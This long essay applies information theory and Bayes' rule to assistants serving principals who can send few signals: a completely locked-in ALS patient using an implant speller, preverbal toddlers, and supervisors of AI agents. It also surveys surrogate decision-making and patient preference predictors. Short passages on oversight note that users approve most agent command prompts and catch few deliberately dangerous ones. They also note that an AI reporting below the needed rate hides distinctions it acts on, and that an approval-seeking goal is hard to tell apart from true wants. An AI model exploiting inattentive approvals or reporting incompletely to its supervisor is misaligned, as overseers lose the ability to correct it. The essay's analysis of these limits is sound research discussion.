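# Aligning AI to principals who can communicate only a few bits

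## People who can tell an AI very little

An AI assistant can serve someone well only if it learns what that person wants. Most people can explain what they want at length, and explain further when the assistant gets it wrong. Some people can't, because paralysis has left them with a single usable signal, because they have not yet learned to talk, or because they can't judge the work they are supposed to direct. Each of them is a *principal*, the person an assistant acts for and whose goals it should serve. The *assistant* is usually an AI system, although a parent, nurse or aide often does the same job.

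One such principal is a German-speaking man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. By the time surgeons placed two electrode arrays in the motor areas of his brain, he could no longer reliably control even his eye movements. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how he spelled messages. A synthetic voice offered groups of letters and then single letters. He accepted or refused each one by raising or lowering the firing rate of a few neurons, which he heard as the pitch of a tone. Each character took him about a minute. One message came out as "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which the researchers translate as "head always straight". On other days he asked for a beer and invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him.

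A child of about a year has plenty to express but no agreed code for expressing it. *A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) presents parents' notes on infants of 11 to 14 months. The infants pointed at a window they wanted opened, a glass they wanted water in, the door their father was about to leave through, and an object that had once hurt them. The gesture is the same each time, so the adult has to work out what the infant means from what they both know is going on.

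A programmer can say anything to an AI coding agent, but may spend much of a session only pressing a button. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can display a command and wait for a yes or a no before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. In a company study that swapped a clearly dangerous command into each paid tester's session, the testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands.

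In all these situations, the principal could want any of a great many things but gives few signals about which one, and some of those signals are wrong or ambiguous. Whoever acts on them has to rely on prior beliefs about the person to work out the rest, so the quality of the help depends heavily on how good those beliefs are.

### Bits, noise and Bayes' rule

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, gives a way to measure the gap. Its unit is the *bit*, the information in one error-free answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the possibilities, so twenty can single out one item among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A skilled player of twenty questions can in principle do this, but only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half, which a question as specific as "Is it this pen?" almost never does.

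Goals are seldom equally likely, and this helps. Suppose an aide believes that the man with ALS wants one of four things tonight: his head moved (probability 1/2), gel on his eyes (1/4), socks (1/8) or music (1/8). These starting probabilities are the aide's *prior*. The *entropy* of a set of possibilities measures how uncertain the assistant is about them, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the sum runs over all of them. The sum is 1.75 bits for the four wishes, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The aide can average 1.75 questions by asking about the head first, then the eyes, then the socks, since half of the time one question is enough. A sharp prior reduces the number of questions needed, but it does damage when it is wrong. If the man wants something that is not on the list, the aide will never discover it with these questions.

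So far this section has assumed that every answer is correct. A *channel* is the means by which the principal's signals reach the assistant, including its speed and its errors. It is *noisy* when the signal that arrives can differ from the one the principal sent. Errors compound, so if each answer is right nine times in ten, a chain of twenty is entirely right only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). Nine in ten is a realistic figure, since Chaudhary and colleagues report that their participant's median accuracy was 90 percent in the practice rounds just before he spelled.

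Repeating and cross-checking questions can repair the damage, at a price that Shannon's theory fixes. When a yes-or-no channel errs with probability e, equally often in both directions and independently each time, one answer delivers at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) bits.

If each yes-or-no answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it conveys at most 0.53 bits on average. Finding one item in a million with near certainty therefore takes at least 38 answers, no matter which questions the assistant asks.

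*Bayes' rule* is the procedure for combining a prior with a signal that may be wrong. It yields the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the signal has arrived:

P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) / P(signal)

Suppose the aide asks "Socks?" and the channel returns a yes. The probability of a yes is 0.9 if the man wants socks and 0.1 if he doesn't. Since the prior for socks was only 1/8, the posterior is (0.9 × 0.125) / (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875), or about 0.56. If the aide had asked "Head?", where the prior was 1/2, a yes would have given a posterior of 0.9. The same signal can therefore justify acting after "Head?" but leave the aide with little better than a coin toss after "Socks?" A second yes about the socks would raise the posterior to 0.92 if the errors in the two answers are independent.

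Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same rule to an assistant that receives ambiguous written requests. After every message, the assistant's belief in a possible intent is proportional to its earlier belief multiplied by the probability that a user with that intent would have sent that message. Since nobody can list every intent a user might have, a language model proposes a small set of candidates and scores how well each fits the conversation. The hard part is estimating how likely a user with a given intent is to send a particular message. This requires a model of how that person behaves, and for an unfamiliar principal the assistant may have hardly anything to base it on. For example, it may not know how likely a child who wants the window open is to point at it rather than reach for it or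 cry.

### How the three cases differ

*Locked-in syndrome* leaves a person conscious but almost wholly paralysed after a brainstem stroke, an injury, or a progressive disease such as ALS. Canny, Vansteensel and colleagues (2023) describe the usual three types in *Boosting brain–computer interfaces with functional electrical stimulation*. In the classical form, the person cannot speak or move the limbs or face but can still move the eyes. In the incomplete form, some other voluntary movement also remains. In the total or complete form, the person cannot move the eyes either. Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, tend to speak of a *locked-in state* while the person can control their gaze and a *completely locked-in state* once no muscle gives a reliable signal. People with ALS may progress from the first state to the second, whereas after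 a stroke or injury the condition usually remains stable or improves. In the completely locked-in state, it is hard for others to establish even that the person is conscious, as Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*. The syndrome is rare. Norway's national register listed 51 people with it in 2021, in a population of 5.5 million, according to Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*.

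A locked-in adult already has goals and has full authority over their own life, but can communicate very little. Those goals may differ from the ones they had before falling ill. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8 percent of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and another 38.9 percent were unsure. It also argues that serious injury can change what a patient values. An assistant that relied on what its principal used to say about such a life could go badly wrong. Others may also have to exercise the person's authority for them. The man who spelled out his wish for a beer had no working way to express a wish when consent was needed for his implant, so the relatives who were legally responsible for him signed.

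Young children signal often, but their meaning can be hard to tell. Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, coded an hour of home video for each of 47 toddlers aged 13 to 23 months. The toddlers started about 55 exchanges an hour, using just four gestures: reaching, pointing, giving and holding something out. Two trained coders who classified the toddlers' intentions from the same recordings agreed 85 percent of the time. When the context did not settle the intention, they had to code the gesture as expressive, meaning that the child wanted to share attention or a feeling. Half of all the exchanges were coded this way, some of them presumably by default. Parents have the same trouble in real time. Golinkoff (1986), in *I beg your pardon?*, watched preverbal infants at lunch in their highchairs and found that their signals often failed. Mother and infant then worked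 out the meaning together, with the infant altering the signal and the mother trying again.

A child's goals are also still forming, partly shaped by whoever responds to them, and guardians have the authority to decide. An assistant for a child therefore answers to two parties, only one of whom can give it instructions in words. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old who told a talking toy "I'm sad". The toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot, and suggested keeping the fun going. A mother at Golinkoff's lunch table would have had more chances to understand the child. The researchers therefore want such toys kept in shared family rooms, where a parent can follow the exchange.

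The supervisor of a capable AI system has settled goals, authority and full use of language, but can't judge everything that needs judging, so the channel is narrow only relative to the task. An answer that is yes 97 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.19 bits, which is the most it can convey on average. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and an answer with those odds can convey up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much. People probably have stronger opinions about plans than about shell commands, though Anthropic also notes that most of the commands are likely to be routine and safe, in which case a long run of approvals partly reflects commands that deserved approval.

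The figures on dangerous commands reflect inattention more than inability, since a tester who had read the prompt slowly would probably have refused it. Supervision is harder when the supervisor could not assess the work even with time and good will. Methods for a weaker supervisor to judge or train a stronger system are called *scalable oversight*. They include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

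### The objection to grouping them

A disabled adult might fairly resent being grouped with toddlers. The grouping can demean by implying that someone who cannot speak has a childish mind. It can also mislead, because conduct that suits one case does harm in another. A parent may rightly overrule a child's wish for a third biscuit, but an aide should not overrule a locked-in man's wish for a beer merely because the aide thinks it silly.

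The comparison between a locked-in adult and a one-year-old applies only to the communication channel. Two people can present an assistant with the same number of possible goals, the same few signals and the same error rate, yet differ completely in competence and legal standing, so we can't infer either from the size of the channel. Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *Locked-in syndrome*, reconstructed the life history of a locked-in man of 54 from interviews and autobiographical documents that he and his wife supplied, which nobody could do with a one-year-old at any bit rate.

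After repeated failures to obtain sentences from completely locked-in people with ALS, some researchers suggested that people who can no longer act on their intentions stop forming them. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote that a single completely locked-in person forming a sentence would disprove this hypothesis, among others, and their participant went on to form sentences, including a request for goulash soup. The earlier researchers had mistaken an inability to communicate for a lack of intentions. Relatives and carers make a milder error of the same kind when they assume that a locked-in person's quality of life is worse than that person would say it is. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note this pattern from earlier studies in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*.

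I think the reply has one weakness. A patient's ability to communicate is distinct in principle from their competence to make decisions, but the two are hard to tell apart at the bedside.

People with any form of the syndrome remain conscious, but Voity and colleagues report that many still have some difficulty with complex sentences, mental calculation and working memory. A wrong answer may therefore come from the eye-tracker, a badly worded question or the person, and the assistant can't tell which from the answer alone. It can sensibly respond to that doubt by asking shorter questions, but it should still leave the decision to the person.

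### Three bodies of work

Three bodies of work address how to serve such principals. An *assistance game* is a two-player game with one shared reward, in which only the human knows what earns it. The theory, which goes back to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about how both players should behave. A *clarification policy* is a rule for when an assistant asks, what it asks, and when it stops asking and acts. Under many such policies, the assistant asks the question that should reduce uncertainty the most and stops at a fixed threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead weigh how much an answer would improve the eventual action against the burden of asking. They pose the problem as an assistance game, so the two literatures overlap. Their experiments, though, used language models in place of human users.

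Clinicians who work with people who can barely communicate use *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC), the methods and devices that supplement or replace speech. These range from blinks and letter boards to eye-trackers and brain implants. According to Voity and colleagues, clinicians first confirm that the patient is conscious and has a reliable yes and no, such as two blinks for yes and one for no, before they try anything more elaborate. The simplest way to spell needs no equipment. As Canny and colleagues describe it, a partner recites the letters aloud, and the locked-in person blinks at the right one.

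## Comparing what the principal can send with what the task needs

Before an assistant decides how to use a narrow channel, somebody should find out how many bits the principal can send and how many the task requires. A nurse or an engineer can compare the two with simple arithmetic. The comparison sometimes rules out a plan immediately. It can also show that a person who seems unable to communicate can send everything a task needs in an hour or so.

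### Measuring a yes-or-no channel

The *capacity* of the channel is the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry when it is wrong with probability e. The formula given earlier is often written 1 − H(e), where H(e) is the entropy of the error. Answers that are 86.6 percent correct carry up to 0.43 bits each, and answers that are 70 percent correct carry up to 0.12. Singling out one item in a million takes 20 bits, so it needs at least 47 answers at 86.6 percent accuracy, or at least 169, more than three times as many, at 70 percent.

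To estimate e, the assistant needs to ask questions whose answers it already knows, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If a person gets 18 out of 20 right, a 95 percent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 68 to 99 percent, which corresponds to a capacity between 0.10 and 0.91 bits per answer. An assistant that assumes 90 percent accuracy, and so plans on 0.53 bits per answer, may be expecting five times the information it will get.

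Speed matters as well. The *information transfer rate* is the number of bits that a channel delivers per minute once its errors are discounted. Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces usually calculate the bits in one selection among N options as

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

and multiply by the number of selections per minute. P is the probability that the person selects the intended option. With two options the formula reduces to the capacity above. It assumes that all options are equally likely and that mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, which is seldom true of letters.

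### A year of spelling by brain signal

The man with ALS who asked for a beer lost his ways of communicating one at a time. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, he began using an eye-tracker in August 2016, but a year later he could no longer fix his gaze well enough to use it. His family then spelled with him by watching for any movement of his eyes. After that, a computer detected his eye movements electrically, until this method also failed in February 2019. While he could still communicate with his eyes, he had used them to agree to brain surgery. His relatives then signed for him, and a family judge approved the operation after visiting him.

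The two implanted arrays had 64 electrodes each, but the researchers found no usable signal for almost three months after the operation in March 2019. During that time they asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue and feet. On day 86 they changed their approach and introduced the tone. By day 98 he could match a target pitch, and from day 106 he could spell. In the practice blocks before spelling he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, which is the 86.6 percent in the calculation above.

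The speller was slow and often failed. The team held sessions on 135 days over the following year. On 28 of those days, he did not reach the accuracy the team required before starting the speller. He used it on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. That text came to 5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes, or 1.08 a minute. The information transfer rate in the intelligible sessions averaged 5.2 bits a minute and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4.

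That average overstates how much he could communicate. It leaves out the sessions that failed. Spread over all 135 days, the intelligible text comes to about 43 characters a day. The average also counts each letter as nearly log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, as though the speller's 30 options were equally likely. His family could guess many letters from the ones before, so those letters gave them less information.

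Many of his messages, like the one about keeping his head straight, were standing orders. He asked for the headrest to be very high *from now on* and for everybody to put gel on his eyes more often. Such an order takes about as long to spell as a request for tonight, but it stays useful for months. He also tried to improve the channel itself by asking the researchers to turn on word recognition and let him save whole phrases.

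### The retracted study

Two of the scientists behind this work, Ujwal Chaudhary and Niels Birbaumer, had made a broader claim five years earlier. *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with advanced ALS had learned to answer yes or no through changes in the brain's blood oxygen level, measured with near-infrared light. Two of the four were already completely locked in. RealKM's *2017's top 100 journal articles* (2018) gives their reported accuracy as above 70 percent in every case.

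PLOS, the journal's publisher, announced that the patients had responded very positively to questions about their lives. Birbaumer hoped these answers would lead more people with ALS to choose to live on a ventilator when their breathing failed.

The journal retracted the paper in December 2019 (*Retraction*, 2019). Scherer (2019) had already asked, in the subtitle of *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary in the same journal, whether the same data and methods had given different results. A commission at the University of Tübingen then recommended the retraction. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists the commission's concerns: selective choice of data, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and an incorrect analysis that might have corrupted the data. The university announced that two neuroscientists had committed misconduct but did not name them.

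Even if the accuracy figures were sound, a single yes to "Are you glad to be alive?" at 70 percent accuracy would raise an even prior only to 0.7. A family deciding about a ventilator would want to be much surer than that, and asking again helps only if the errors are independent.

The retraction is a reason to read the 2022 study warily, especially since three of its authors rated the intelligibility of the speller's output themselves. But its evidence is harder to produce by accident. A classifier that guesses will match the expected yes or no half the time, and a flawed analysis can raise that to 70 percent. Guessing would almost never spell out a wish for goulash soup, as the man did. He also correctly spelled his own name, his son's and his wife's on his first three days with the speller. This time the researchers published source data with their figures. Still, the study had only one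 participant, and nobody knows how many completely locked-in people could do the same.

### When silence counts as an answer

*Motor Imagery for Severely Motor-Impaired Patients* (Höhne, Holz and colleagues, 2014) describes a 45-year-old man whose only known voluntary movement was an unreliable thumb movement. He pressed a button once for yes and twice for no. A press typically took him 12 seconds, but in about 40 percent of cases it took tens of seconds. When he meant no, the second press might come very late or not at all, and the carer would then take the single press as a yes. At best he could send 2 bits a minute, and sometimes he could not communicate at all for several hours.

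The only possible error in his code is that a no arrives as a yes, which happens when the second press goes missing. This matters because refusals are the answers a carer most needs to get right. Suppose, for illustration, that the second press goes missing four times in ten and that he is equally likely to want or not want whatever the carer proposes. Two presses then certainly mean no, but a single press means yes with probability 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71. The carer therefore hears yes 70 percent of the time, although he means it only 50 percent of the time.

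The carer can fix this by asking each question both ways, for example "Shall I raise your head?" and then "Shall I leave your head as it is?" One answer should be a no, and a no is reliable in this code, so a yes and a no together give the carer a clear answer. If both answers are yes, a press has gone missing and the carer should ask again.

Treating silence as a refusal is no safer. The family of the man with ALS counted any visible eye movement as a yes and the lack of one as a no. If he fell asleep, or moved his eyes too slightly for anyone to see, they would take it as a no. With the implant, he had to hold the tone high or low to answer either yes or no, typically for half a second. If he did neither, the software recorded a time-out.

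A time-out loses far less information than an error. If 13.4 percent of answers are wrong and nobody knows which, the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.43. If the same 13.4 percent are missing and the assistant can detect this, the capacity falls only to 0.87, because the rest arrive intact. Höhne and colleagues applied this to the brain–computer interface they built for the man with the button and three other patients. The computer did nothing when a signal was too uncertain, which reduced the patients' unintended moves but made the interface somewhat slower.

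### Faster implants, toddlers and supervisors

Implants that decode attempted speech are far faster. In 2025 Card and colleagues reported that a man with ALS had used one at home for almost two years at about 56 words a minute, roughly 300 times the speed of the letter speller. But this man could still move his eyes and make some sounds. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the people with ALS in earlier implant trials also seem to have kept some muscle control, whereas their own participant had lost all of it. His electrodes went on recording neurons on many channels, but the activity of only a few of those neurons changed with his intentions. The researchers suspect that the cause was the disease itself or the long absence of feedback from his muscles. The people who have gained most from the faster implants are therefore those who have lost their speech but can still make some other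 movements.

An error rate is harder to measure for a toddler, because adults rarely have an independent record of what the child meant, but an upper limit on the information sent is still easy to work out. The toddlers in the home-video study started about 55 exchanges an hour with four gestures. A choice among four gestures carries at most 2 bits, so the choice of gesture supplies at most 110 bits an hour, or a little under 2 a minute. A point also picks out an object, which adds at most 4 bits if 16 things are in sight and the adult follows the line of the finger correctly.

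A supervisor who compares two pieces of work and picks the better one sends at most one bit, however long the pieces are. Raters often disagree, which shows that the true figure is lower. Suppose two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate and agree on 75 percent of pairs. Each is then right about 85 percent of the time, and each choice carries at most 0.40 bits. A rater who makes one such choice a minute sends information at a thirteenth of the rate the locked-in man achieved in his intelligible sessions.

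The supervisor could write a paragraph instead, but it would take him hours. The calculation also assumes that the raters want the same thing and sometimes misjudge it. If they want different things, averaging their choices may satisfy neither of them.

### Estimating the demand

The number of bits a task needs depends on how many outcomes the assistant has to tell apart, counting only differences that would change its action. If the head of a bed tilts from 0 to 60 degrees and the man only cares which 5-degree band it is in, there are 12 possible settings and the assistant needs 3.6 bits. Halving the width of the bands adds one bit. Ten unrelated settings like this take 36 bits, which is about seven minutes on the speller at its average rate, or less if the assistant has a good prior.

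Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves something similar for a much more general problem. N parties, some human and some artificial, have M objectives to settle. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The parties start with their own beliefs and private knowledge. They exchange messages until, on every objective, any two of them expect values within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi shows that in some cases every possible way of communicating requires on the order of

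M N² log(1/ε) bits.

The parties in the proof reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, tell the truth and hear each other without noise, so real parties could only do worse.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the hard case behind the proof. For each objective, every party holds a random whole number from a range of size 2ⁿ, and the parties must agree on the sum of these numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If one party has sent t bits about its number, another party's estimate will be within ε with probability at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. Agreement with probability 1 − δ therefore takes at least log₂ [(1 − δ)/2ε] bits, which is 5.6 bits per objective when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For a thousand objectives, one principal and one assistant would need about 5,600 bits, or 18 hours of intelligible spelling, or about 14,000 comparisons at 0.40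 bits each.

The N² in the formula seems less well supported than the rest. The earlier version of the proof adds up the bits for every pair of parties separately. In its own example, however, the parties could pass a running total from one to the next and then send the result back, using a number of bits roughly proportional to N. The difference disappears when there is only one principal and one assistant.

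A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Its numbers are random and unrelated, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. Agreement is also a weaker condition than being right. Two parties who share a prior and know nothing else agree before either sends a bit, but an assistant in that position would still have no idea what its principal wants.

In one of Nayebi's positive results, the parties can replace exact numbers with "high", "medium" and "low", measured against a public estimate that everyone updates as the messages come in. The limit on how many messages they need stays the same up to a constant factor. A person who can only indicate "more", "less" or "about right" can therefore still take part, although the process may take a very long time.

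Two parties may need to exchange many more bits if they start with different beliefs. For one broad class of protocols, in which no single bit may shift the probabilities too sharply, Nayebi adds a term Dν to log(1/ε). D is the number of possible states, which can be enormous, and ν measures how far apart the parties' priors are, so the term is zero if they share a prior. Nayebi advises agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating on the situations where a mistake would be dangerous.

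### Feedback that repetition cannot improve

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models the human side in more detail. What a person truly wants first has to become a judgement, and the person then has to express that judgement as a rating or a choice. Each stage has a capacity, and the narrower stage limits the whole. Suppose that the assistant has to work out which of K sets of values it is serving, that all K are equally likely, and that any wrong identification counts as a failure. If the feedback carries at most C bits, the assistant fails at least this often:

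1 − (C + 1)/log₂ K

An AI choosing among 1,024 sets of values with 4 bits of feedback fails at least half the time. It needs at least 8 bits to have any chance of getting the failure rate down to 10 percent.

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the error below this floor. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each new label concerns a new target, so each target gets only C bits. A person whose wishes do not change can answer repeatedly, and the bits add up.

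Repetition fails when information is lost in the judgement itself. A supervisor who cannot tell secure code from insecure code will rate them alike however often someone asks. Cao has not measured the capacity of either stage and lists doing so as a priority for future work, so the floor for an actual group of raters is still unknown.

The AI also has to send information to its supervisor. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) describes two agents that follow the same events, a stronger one that can tell more situations apart and a weaker one. In one example, the stronger agent distinguishes 781 classes of history and the weaker one 289. If all classes occur equally often, the stronger agent has to send at least log₂ (781/289), or about 1.4 bits, at every step. Below that rate, the weaker agent cannot fully follow what the stronger one intends, whatever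 code they use. An AI system that reports to its supervisor below the required rate leaves out distinctions that it acts on.

### Are values simple enough to learn?

Most wants are related to one another, and a principal with a narrow channel relies on that. Suppose a person's wishes depend on 1,000 independent quantities, and the assistant must know each to one part in 16, which takes 4 bits. The total is 4,000 bits, or nearly 13 hours of spelling at 5.2 bits a minute. If only ten of the 1,000 matter to this person, identifying those ten takes 78 bits, because there are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose them. Learning their values takes another 40 bits, for a total of 118 bits, or about 23 minutes.

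The table compares these demands with three of the channels. The times are minimums, since they assume that no bit goes to waste.

| Channel | One item in a million (20 bits) | Ten quantities that matter out of 1,000 (118 bits) | 1,000 unrelated objectives (5,600 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb button at its best, 2 bits a minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 47 hours |
| Implant speller in intelligible sessions, 5.2 bits a minute | 4 minutes | 23 minutes | 18 hours |
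| One comparison a minute, 0.40 bits each | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 233 hours |

Figures like these are the basis for the argument that an assistant can learn a person's values from few signals only if the values are *low-dimensional*, meaning that a small number of quantities determines them. Everyday life gives some reason to think they are, since a new aide can usually learn a patient's routine within weeks, from far fewer corrections than a thousand independent quantities would require.

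An aide's quick learning is weaker evidence than it looks that a patient's values are simple, because the aide arrives with a lifetime's knowledge of what people are like. The values could be very complicated and still leave the aide little to learn, if most of the complication is common to everyone. The aide also discovers mistakes only in situations that arise, so if something matters to the patient once in ten years, the aide could be wrong about it the whole time without anyone noticing.

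### Does pretraining supply the missing bits?

An AI system can start with background knowledge too. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Thirty trillion tokens, or word fragments, amount to roughly 10¹⁵ bits, which is more than the model can store. Some alignment researchers see pretraining as the way around the lower bounds. They argue that human values may be large and intricate, but if the text reveals them, the model has already learned them, and human feedback only has to identify them among the things the model has learned.

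Others reply that this only changes where the required information comes from. A pointer is a short index into a large space of possibilities, and it has no meaning until the AI has learned in training to distinguish them. They conclude that the lower bound applies regardless of the source of the bits. The first camp agrees, but answers that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

Both sides have a point. Pretraining does not reduce the total information a task needs, but most of that information can come from text other people have already written, which is what matters to a principal with a narrow channel. A man who spells one character a minute is much better off if he doesn't have to explain what a head massage is or why dry eyes hurt. He still has to supply whatever the text leaves open, such as whether he wants the massage tonight.

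A harder objection is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. "Do what he wants" and "do what he would approve of if asked" lead to the same action almost every time, so almost every answer the principal gives fits both. Suppose they lead to different actions in one situation in a thousand. One bit is enough to tell them apart, but an assistant that asks about random situations will need a thousand questions on average to reach one whose answer contains that bit. Nayebi proves a related bound for agents that learn about each other by sampling: if their priors differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before their conversation can begin. An assistant could settle the matter with one question by setting up the rare situation, but only if it already suspected the difference.

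## Choosing what to assume before any signal arrives

An assistant that receives few signals acts mostly on what it believed before they came. Suppose an aide is 90 percent sure that the man with ALS wants the radio on tonight, because he has wanted it every night this month. The aide asks, and a no comes back over a channel that is right 70 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he wants the radio is now

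(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

An aide who goes with the likelier possibility turns the radio on, although the man may just have refused it. A second independent no lowers the probability that he wants it on to 0.62, and a third lowers it below one half. If the aide had started out 99 percent sure, that would have taken six noes. A single contrary answer changes which possibility is likelier only when the channel's accuracy is higher than the prior probability. Robots that take human corrections literally have a similar limit, since no correction works if their prior for the true goal is too low.

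If the aide's 90 percent was justified, the radio is the better guess. A month of evenings is decent evidence. Other priors rest on an old remark, a relative's opinion, statistics about similar people or a language model's guess, and each fails in a different way.

### What the person said earlier

Earlier statements are the most personal evidence available, but often there are none. A one-year-old has made no statements at all. Most adults never write an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment they would want if they could not decide. Those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

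People also change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that had asked 5,711 patients about their care at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. That overstates the instability, because the review counted anyone who changed even once, and asking more often gives careless answers more chances to look like changes of mind. Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61 percent gave a stable answer about whether extending life was important to them, compared with at least 80 percent for each of five other priorities, such as comfort and independence.

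In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them. Nine revised at least one of their stated preferences within five rounds, as new scenarios brought up details they had not considered. Some of them changed a numeric setting to steer the agent, so a revision did not always mean that the person's preference had changed.

An assistant should trust a person's old statement less as time passes, and much less once the person's condition has changed. But it should not discard the statement, which may still be the best evidence the assistant has.

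### What relatives know

When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a spouse or child. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgment*. Researchers test this by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

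Later work has not changed the figure much. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 percent in studies that included dementia or a similar condition, with results from 33 to 100 percent. Both extremes came from one experiment with 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who just heard a description did. Relatives may fail partly because they and the patient picture different things. The evidence on talking beforehand is mixed. In one of the larger studies that Clayton and colleagues list, detailed discussion was associated with nearly double the odds of a correct prediction. In another, it made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

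Even the 68 percent figure may overstate how well surrogates know an individual patient's wishes. In one of its four scenarios, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted 192 of the choices correctly, but 195 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Agreement across all four scenarios was 76.5 percent, mostly because the surrogates knew what people in general want. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

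Some of the error comes from the surrogates' own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that partners try to respect each other's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside, and that they may also differ in how much risk they will accept.

A relative's firm "he'd want that" gives an assistant about as much evidence as one answer over the 70 percent channel, so a single no from the man himself over that channel would cancel it. Relatives probably predict choices about radios and pillows better than choices about ventilators, because they see the everyday choices being made, but these studies did not test that.

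### Statistics about similar people

If relatives mostly report what people in general want, a computer might predict a patient's wishes just as accurately. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested this with one crude rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates facing the same scenarios. Both scores are probably high because the scenarios were easy, covering familiar conditions such as coma.

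A rule that predicts well on average can still serve an unusual person badly. This rule assumes that people want to live only if they have some prospect of communicating, so it predicts that a completely locked-in patient with no prospect of a working implant would rather die. That assumption came from surveys of the American public, and very few respondents can have known what such a life is like.

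Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the proposal as surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments, then using traits such as age, gender, education and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first version that uses machine learning, with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, better than the person's partner did. How good that accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If two thirds did, always guessing yes would be right about 67 percent of the time.

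The main objection to the predictor concerns autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises the critics' argument that a decision about someone's treatment should rest on that person's own values and not on correlations with race, age or income. They would object even to a correct prediction, because it would be correct for reasons unrelated to the patient's own thinking.

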